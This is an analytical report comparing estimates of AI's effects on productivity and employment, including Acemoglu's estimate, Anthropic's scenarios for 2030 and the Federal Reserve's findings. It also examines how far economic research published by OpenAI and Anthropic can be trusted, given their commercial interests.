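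MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu used the same basic method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) but reached a far lower number. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most about 0.66% over a decade. Labour earns around 60% of national income, so Anthropic's 1.8 points a year correspond to roughly 11% over the decade on Acemoglu's measure, about sixteen times his estimate.

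Acemoglu's calculation has three main steps:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- On those tasks, AI would save 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives the 0.66%.

The second step matters most. If firms automated every task in the first step, his result would rise from 0.66% to about 2.9%. Replacing his 27% saving with Anthropic's 80% would then raise it to about 8.5%, close to Anthropic's figure. So the dispute is mainly about how much of the economy will adopt AI within a decade, and secondarily about how much time each use saves.

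Some of Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His 27% figure came from experiments with models from 2023 or earlier, and his adoption rate came from a study of computer vision, not language models. Anthropic's assumption of full adoption is too high. Its savings estimates also come from people who chose to bring a task to Claude, presumably because they expected it to help.

### Three scenarios for 2030

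Anthropic's economists have since treated the extent of adoption as an open question. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) models three possible paths for the US economy. The table combines its figures with the task shares and unemployment rates in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI performs | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
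|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | up 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | nearly 12% |

Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and its task share of 4% is close to his 4.6%. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the task share grows about eightfold. The GDP gain grows more, about twentyfold, because each use of AI also becomes more productive.

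In the model, AI displaces people from cognitive occupations, such as office and professional jobs, and they must look for work elsewhere. In the extreme scenario, pay ends up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in other jobs than it would have been without AI. Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly displaced workers can change occupations, such as a software engineer becoming an electrician.

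Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions. They leave out advances in robotics, which could threaten the physical jobs that displaced workers move into. Their model also leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause further job losses.

Almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Calm employment figures in 2026 are therefore compatible with any of them.

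### Chatterji, McCrory and the Federal Reserve

McCrory has been the more explicit of the two chief economists about job loss. In a July 2026 essay, he argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, which was 4.2% in June. Updated data still showed that conditions for workers in exposed jobs had not worsened relative to those for other workers. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes his forecast in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*: "I don’t expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". McCrory was referring to increases caused by AI, and he acknowledged that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years.

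Chatterji's team emphasises the reorganisation of jobs. His 2025 paper found that ChatGPT is valuable mainly for decision support, and Chin and Richmond expect the daily tasks in many jobs to change. They caution that crossover doesn't show which occupations will gain or lose jobs. Their conclusion is compatible with McCrory's but harder to disprove, because a job can be reorganised whether employment rises or falls.

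In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judged AI's labour-market effects so far to be "small and somewhat mixed", with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. This supports McCrory on both unemployment and young workers. The paper's labour section reviews existing research and may draw on some of the same studies, so its support is not fully independent.

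Carollo and colleagues found small effects on productivity too, and they attribute most of the recent US pickup to causes that predate generative AI. Their findings are compatible with Anthropic's 1.8-point estimate, which assumes adoption across the economy, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. But nobody has yet seen a gain of that size in national statistics.

Chatterji's reorganisation thesis is harder to check against the Fed paper, because workers can exchange tasks without changing total employment. Carollo and colleagues expect most of the transition to lie ahead. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the interviews in which Anthropic's customers described hiring less and before most of the year covered by McCrory's forecast.

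## How far can economic evidence from an AI company be trusted?

Outsiders can reasonably trust what OpenAI and Anthropic report about broad trends in their customers' requests, but they have less reason to trust either company's interpretation of those trends. They also have little way of knowing what the companies decided not to study.

The companies that hold the records also have the most to gain or lose from the findings. OpenAI earns more if employers believe that ChatGPT makes workers productive, and the same is true of Anthropic and Claude. Both companies were moving towards stock-market listings in August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*), so investors now have a stake in the findings too. But ignoring the companies' research would leave policymakers without the most detailed evidence available.

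Four things can go wrong:

- Selective publication: a company releases the studies that suit it and shelves the others, or never begins them.
- Slanted framing: the numbers are correct, but the headline uses the flattering ones.
- Unrepresentative users: customers of one product differ from workers in general.
- Unrepeatable results: nobody outside the company can check how it labelled the conversations.

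Outsiders can see the last three for themselves by reading the research closely. Selective publication usually comes to light only when an insider talks.

### WIRED's account of OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy. The story relied on four anonymous sources, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT* and left in September 2025, the month it came out. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

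eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) recounts WIRED's story in some detail. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Other outlets made this sound harsher. Futurism wrote that the team was acting like a "propaganda arm", which is Futurism's phrase and not Cunningham's.

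Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded after Cunningham left with an internal message saying he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". According to Futurism, he wanted the company to build solutions and not only publish research. A company can reasonably want to present a bad finding with a plan for dealing with it, but that policy could delay a finding about job losses for a long time, because nobody has a ready plan for those.

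OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. Those points don't address the complaint about which findings the company publishes, though they are a fair reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI has lost interest in economics.

The account is good evidence that some economists at OpenAI thought publishing had become harder, but weak evidence that OpenAI suppressed any particular result, since neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies one. Gizmodo also reports that Chatterji answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. The economists therefore work under an executive with a public-relations job,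 though this doesn't show that he has stopped a study.

Both outlets also cite Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024 and complained of publishing constraints when he left. He said OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. That sounds more like slow, cautious review than a ban on publishing bad news.

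### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has released several unflattering numbers since WIRED's story. Signals, for example, shows that the share of individual ChatGPT messages related to work is falling. The company also employs a labour economist, Alex Martin Richmond, who spoke at its April event *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (2026). When OpenAI invited proposals from outside economists in June, it listed questions including which occupations are seeing displacement, who is not benefiting from AI, and whether customers become dependent on AI platforms. This suggests that OpenAI does not refuse to address these subjects.

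The record better supports a narrower version of the complaint. OpenAI's Signals, task-crossover study and enterprise research describe who uses ChatGPT and for what, but none of them estimates job losses. Anthropic's economists tried to measure AI's effect on unemployment using official survey data that OpenAI's economists could also obtain. Lack of data therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI's studies omit such estimates, though OpenAI may simply have chosen other questions.

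*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is the best single test so far. It linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to employees' job titles and to the financial records of US public companies. The number of tokens (the small units of text that a model produces) grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from existing customers. Forlini noticed that the published chart shows total use almost flat from October to December 2025, but the abstract mentions only rapid growth.

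Forlini also found a table on page 35 showing no significant association between a company's revenue per employee and how heavily its staff used ChatGPT. OpenAI published this result, which counts against the charge of suppression, but it is not among the four findings in the abstract.

The result is less damaging than it looks because the revenue figures date from before the companies began using ChatGPT, as Fortune clarified after publishing Forlini's article. The table therefore suggests that companies with higher revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more intensively. It can't show whether ChatGPT raised their revenue, which is the question Forlini wanted OpenAI to answer.

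OpenAI may have an innocent reason for leaving that question out. The linked data contain 521 annual observations for 417 companies, so most companies had only one financial year with ChatGPT. This reason will weaken as more years of data accumulate. Publishing results on revenue and staffing after adoption, whatever they show, would then be stronger evidence of OpenAI's openness than anything it has released so far.

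### Anthropic's warnings and its data

No comparable complaint from inside Anthropic's economics team seems to have become public. There may be no such conflict, or nobody may have told a reporter about one.

Anthropic's critics have focused on its warnings instead. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. CNN (2025) responded that such warnings "feel more like an ad than a PSA", since a product that can replace that many workers must be very powerful. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". The theory is that frightened lawmakers will pass rules that are too expensive for Anthropic's smaller rivals to follow. Sacks had a stake as well, because the administration he served opposed much of the regulation Anthropic wanted.

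In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), Anthropic wrote, "We are not seeking job displacement", and said it was working to prevent or minimise it. Jack Clark, a cofounder who leads the company's internal think tank, has said that its research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI. These statements of intent do not address the critics' point about incentives.

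The published data are a better answer to the critics, because they give little support to the alarm. McCrory's calm July essay on unemployment shows that Anthropic's chief economist can publish results that fit poorly with what its chief executive says. Lichtenberg called the essay a rebuttal of Amodei, but that is too strong, because Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and McCrory's only to mid-2027.

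Alarming and reassuring findings are both useful to Anthropic. Alarming findings advertise how capable Claude is, and reassuring ones make it easier to sell Claude to employers during a public backlash. Examining the methods is therefore a better way to decide which results to believe than guessing at the company's motives.

Some criticism of these methods is justified. flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* dismisses one Anthropic survey as marketing because staff wrote it up, the questions appeared inside Claude.ai, and users chose whether to answer. Anthropic also had Claude infer respondents' career stage from their answers, which worked for only about half of them, and rate how much more productive they said they had become. The sampling objection is right, because such a survey can't show how many workers benefit from AI. The charge of marketing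 is less convincing, because the survey also found that early-career respondents were much more likely than senior ones to worry about losing their jobs.

McCrory has acknowledged the conflict of interest more directly than most. At a Harvard forum in September 2026, he said he wanted to help Anthropic understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). His team is studying whether the company can steer its technology towards complementing workers instead of replacing them, and he said he did not know whether that was possible. The Crimson reports no case of Anthropic giving up revenue because of this work.

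McCrory also compared a tax on tokens to taxes on carbon or tobacco, as Zhao (2026) reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*. Anthropic charges many of its customers by the token, so the proposal is hard to explain as salesmanship. Jason Furman, who moderated, ended by asking McCrory to come back and say which of his forecasts had been wrong.

### Mistaking the AI industry for the economy

People at AI companies could also mislead without meaning to. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economist Ben Moll suspects AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Moll compares them with the German industry insiders who misjudged the 2022 gas crisis. A chemicals executive could see exactly how much a plant depended on Russian gas, but not how millions of other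 firms and households would adjust.

Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10% to 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Alex Imas (2026) call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they doubt that everything else can change as quickly.

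Programmers can test an AI's output quickly but hospitals often can't, which is a good reason for caution about evidence such as Anthropic's case study of its own workforce.

The objection applies less to the economists these companies employ. Imas himself works for Google, though the essay gives his personal views. Charles Jones, whom Anthropic hired in 2026, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "weak links", the parts of a process that AI doesn't speed up, will probably slow the acceleration in growth. The blog Conversable Economist summed up his medium-term view in the title of a 2026 post, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*. In Anthropic's own model, growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario.

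Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to agree, perhaps because they start from different beliefs about the world and not just about AI. If so, more usage data would not bring them together quickly.

### Economists on the payroll

Jones was one of three prominent professors who joined AI companies between May and July 2026. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia also went to Anthropic, and Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google. Tiku (2026) writes in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, a Washington Post article, that all three are on leave from their universities. The companies offer data and computing power that no university has, as well as better pay and potentially stock options.

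The case for such moves is that these economists can improve the research from inside. Molly Kinder, formerly of the Brookings Institution, expects them to press their employers to release more data. Journal review can take years, and Chatterji argues that publishing quickly lets governments and businesses act "while the window for making decisions is still open".

Kinder also worries about losing independent voices, because few experts know the technology well and have the public's trust. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that ex-academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry wouldn't let them publish. Carson didn't name the companies, so his account isn't evidence against OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. He also chairs a political group that Anthropic helps fund, so he is unlikely to exaggerate the problem.

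The effect can reach people who never work at a lab. Stephen Casper of Harvard said that most people on the floor of his former MIT office had some idea of working for Anthropic one day, and he thinks this narrows what they study and recommend. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) relays a similar argument that if AI companies pay for enough research, economists will drift towards the questions those companies care about, even without censorship.

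Soumaya Keynes of the Financial Times found some evidence for this from the previous technology boom. Her column *هل يسقط الاقتصاديون في فخ «المال والبيانات»؟* (Keynes, 2026), which Al Bayan published in Arabic, cites a study of European research papers that used data from digital platforms. These papers focused disproportionately on consumers, and less on matters such as workers' rights. The study can't show that the platforms caused this, since their data may have been better suited to questions about shoppers. Either way, a policymaker who needed evidence about workers would have less of it.

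Keynes nonetheless found the economists she spoke to cautiously optimistic. One argued that grants such as OpenAI's are too small to make a leading academic change or hide a result. Many of the economists at the labs also expect to return to universities, where a reputation for distorting results would hurt them. Concern for reputation is a good reason to expect little fraud, but fraud is the least likely problem. It is a weaker safeguard against bias in the choice of questions, because economists don't damage their reputations by leaving a study undone.

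Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, has a more basic objection, which would apply even to completely independent research based on usage data. She pushed the company to share that data, but says that watching an employer redesign its workflow would reveal more about coming job losses.

### Which safeguards reduce which risks

| Safeguard | Selective publication | Slanted framing | Unrepresentative users | Unrepeatable results |
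|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside co-authors | No | Partly | No | No |
| Working papers | No | Partly | No | No |
| Regular public data | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Methods fixed in advance | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Research grants | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Access to non-public data | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Outside co-authors can object to a misleading sentence, but they can't make a company release a paper. Their independence also varies. OpenAI's enterprise paper has five authors, two of whom, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, worked on it as paid contractors. The paper discloses this on its first page, and OpenAI separately lists Tambe as one of its economists in residence. The acknowledgments also include a Rob Friedlander, presumably the spokesperson who answered WIRED. This proves little about the content, since press officers often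 help to launch research, but they may also comment on drafts.

Publishing a study as a working paper exposes it to criticism early. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard, was the discussant for the enterprise paper at an NBER meeting, a role that involves criticising the work in front of other specialists. Such critics can find errors in the reasoning and overstatement in the abstract, but neither they nor a journal's referees could find a mislabelled message.

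Regular public data are the best protection against slanted framing, because anyone can ignore the company's headline and calculate a different figure. They also make selective publication more awkward, since people notice when a monthly series stops. Anthropic's Index has a less regular schedule, so it's harder to tell whether the gap since June means anything. Commercial secrecy also limits what the companies release. Chatterji and colleagues analysed a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers, partly to keep readers from learning too much about its enterprise business. Random sampling shouldn't bias the results, but it prevents outsiders from checking the full set.

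McCrory told Keynes that Anthropic's team had committed to a method for measuring disruption in the labour market so that it could not later hide a bad result. This constrains Anthropic, and OpenAI has no obvious equivalent for employment. The constraint would be stronger if Anthropic also committed to publication dates. Outsiders can check the official employment data in the analysis, but the measure of which jobs are exposed depends on Claude's logs.

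Grants and data access are the only safeguards here that could do much about unrepresentative users. OpenAI gives priority to applicants with unusual data, and an economist with payroll records, for example, could compare ChatGPT use with what happened to the workers. A planned public institute would depend less on the labs. More than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to share workplace AI data with it, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

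OpenAI's terms for outside researchers, however, give the company considerable influence. Their work must go through an agreed review before publication, which OpenAI says is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checking for accuracy and privacy is reasonable, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any disagreement about framing. OpenAI doesn't promise in its call for proposals that researchers may publish over its objection, and a memo that need not be public is enough to meet the minimum requirement for written output. The final contracts may be less restrictive. Keynes, writing about the labs in general, also found it unclear how demanding the approvals would be.

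Neither company offers outsiders a way to rerun its classifiers on the original conversations, and OpenAI makes no exception for the researchers it funds. The restriction is reasonable because people type medical and financial details into chatbots and did not agree to let outside economists read them. But outsiders therefore have to take the accuracy of the labels largely on trust, and nearly every figure in Signals and the Index depends on those labels.
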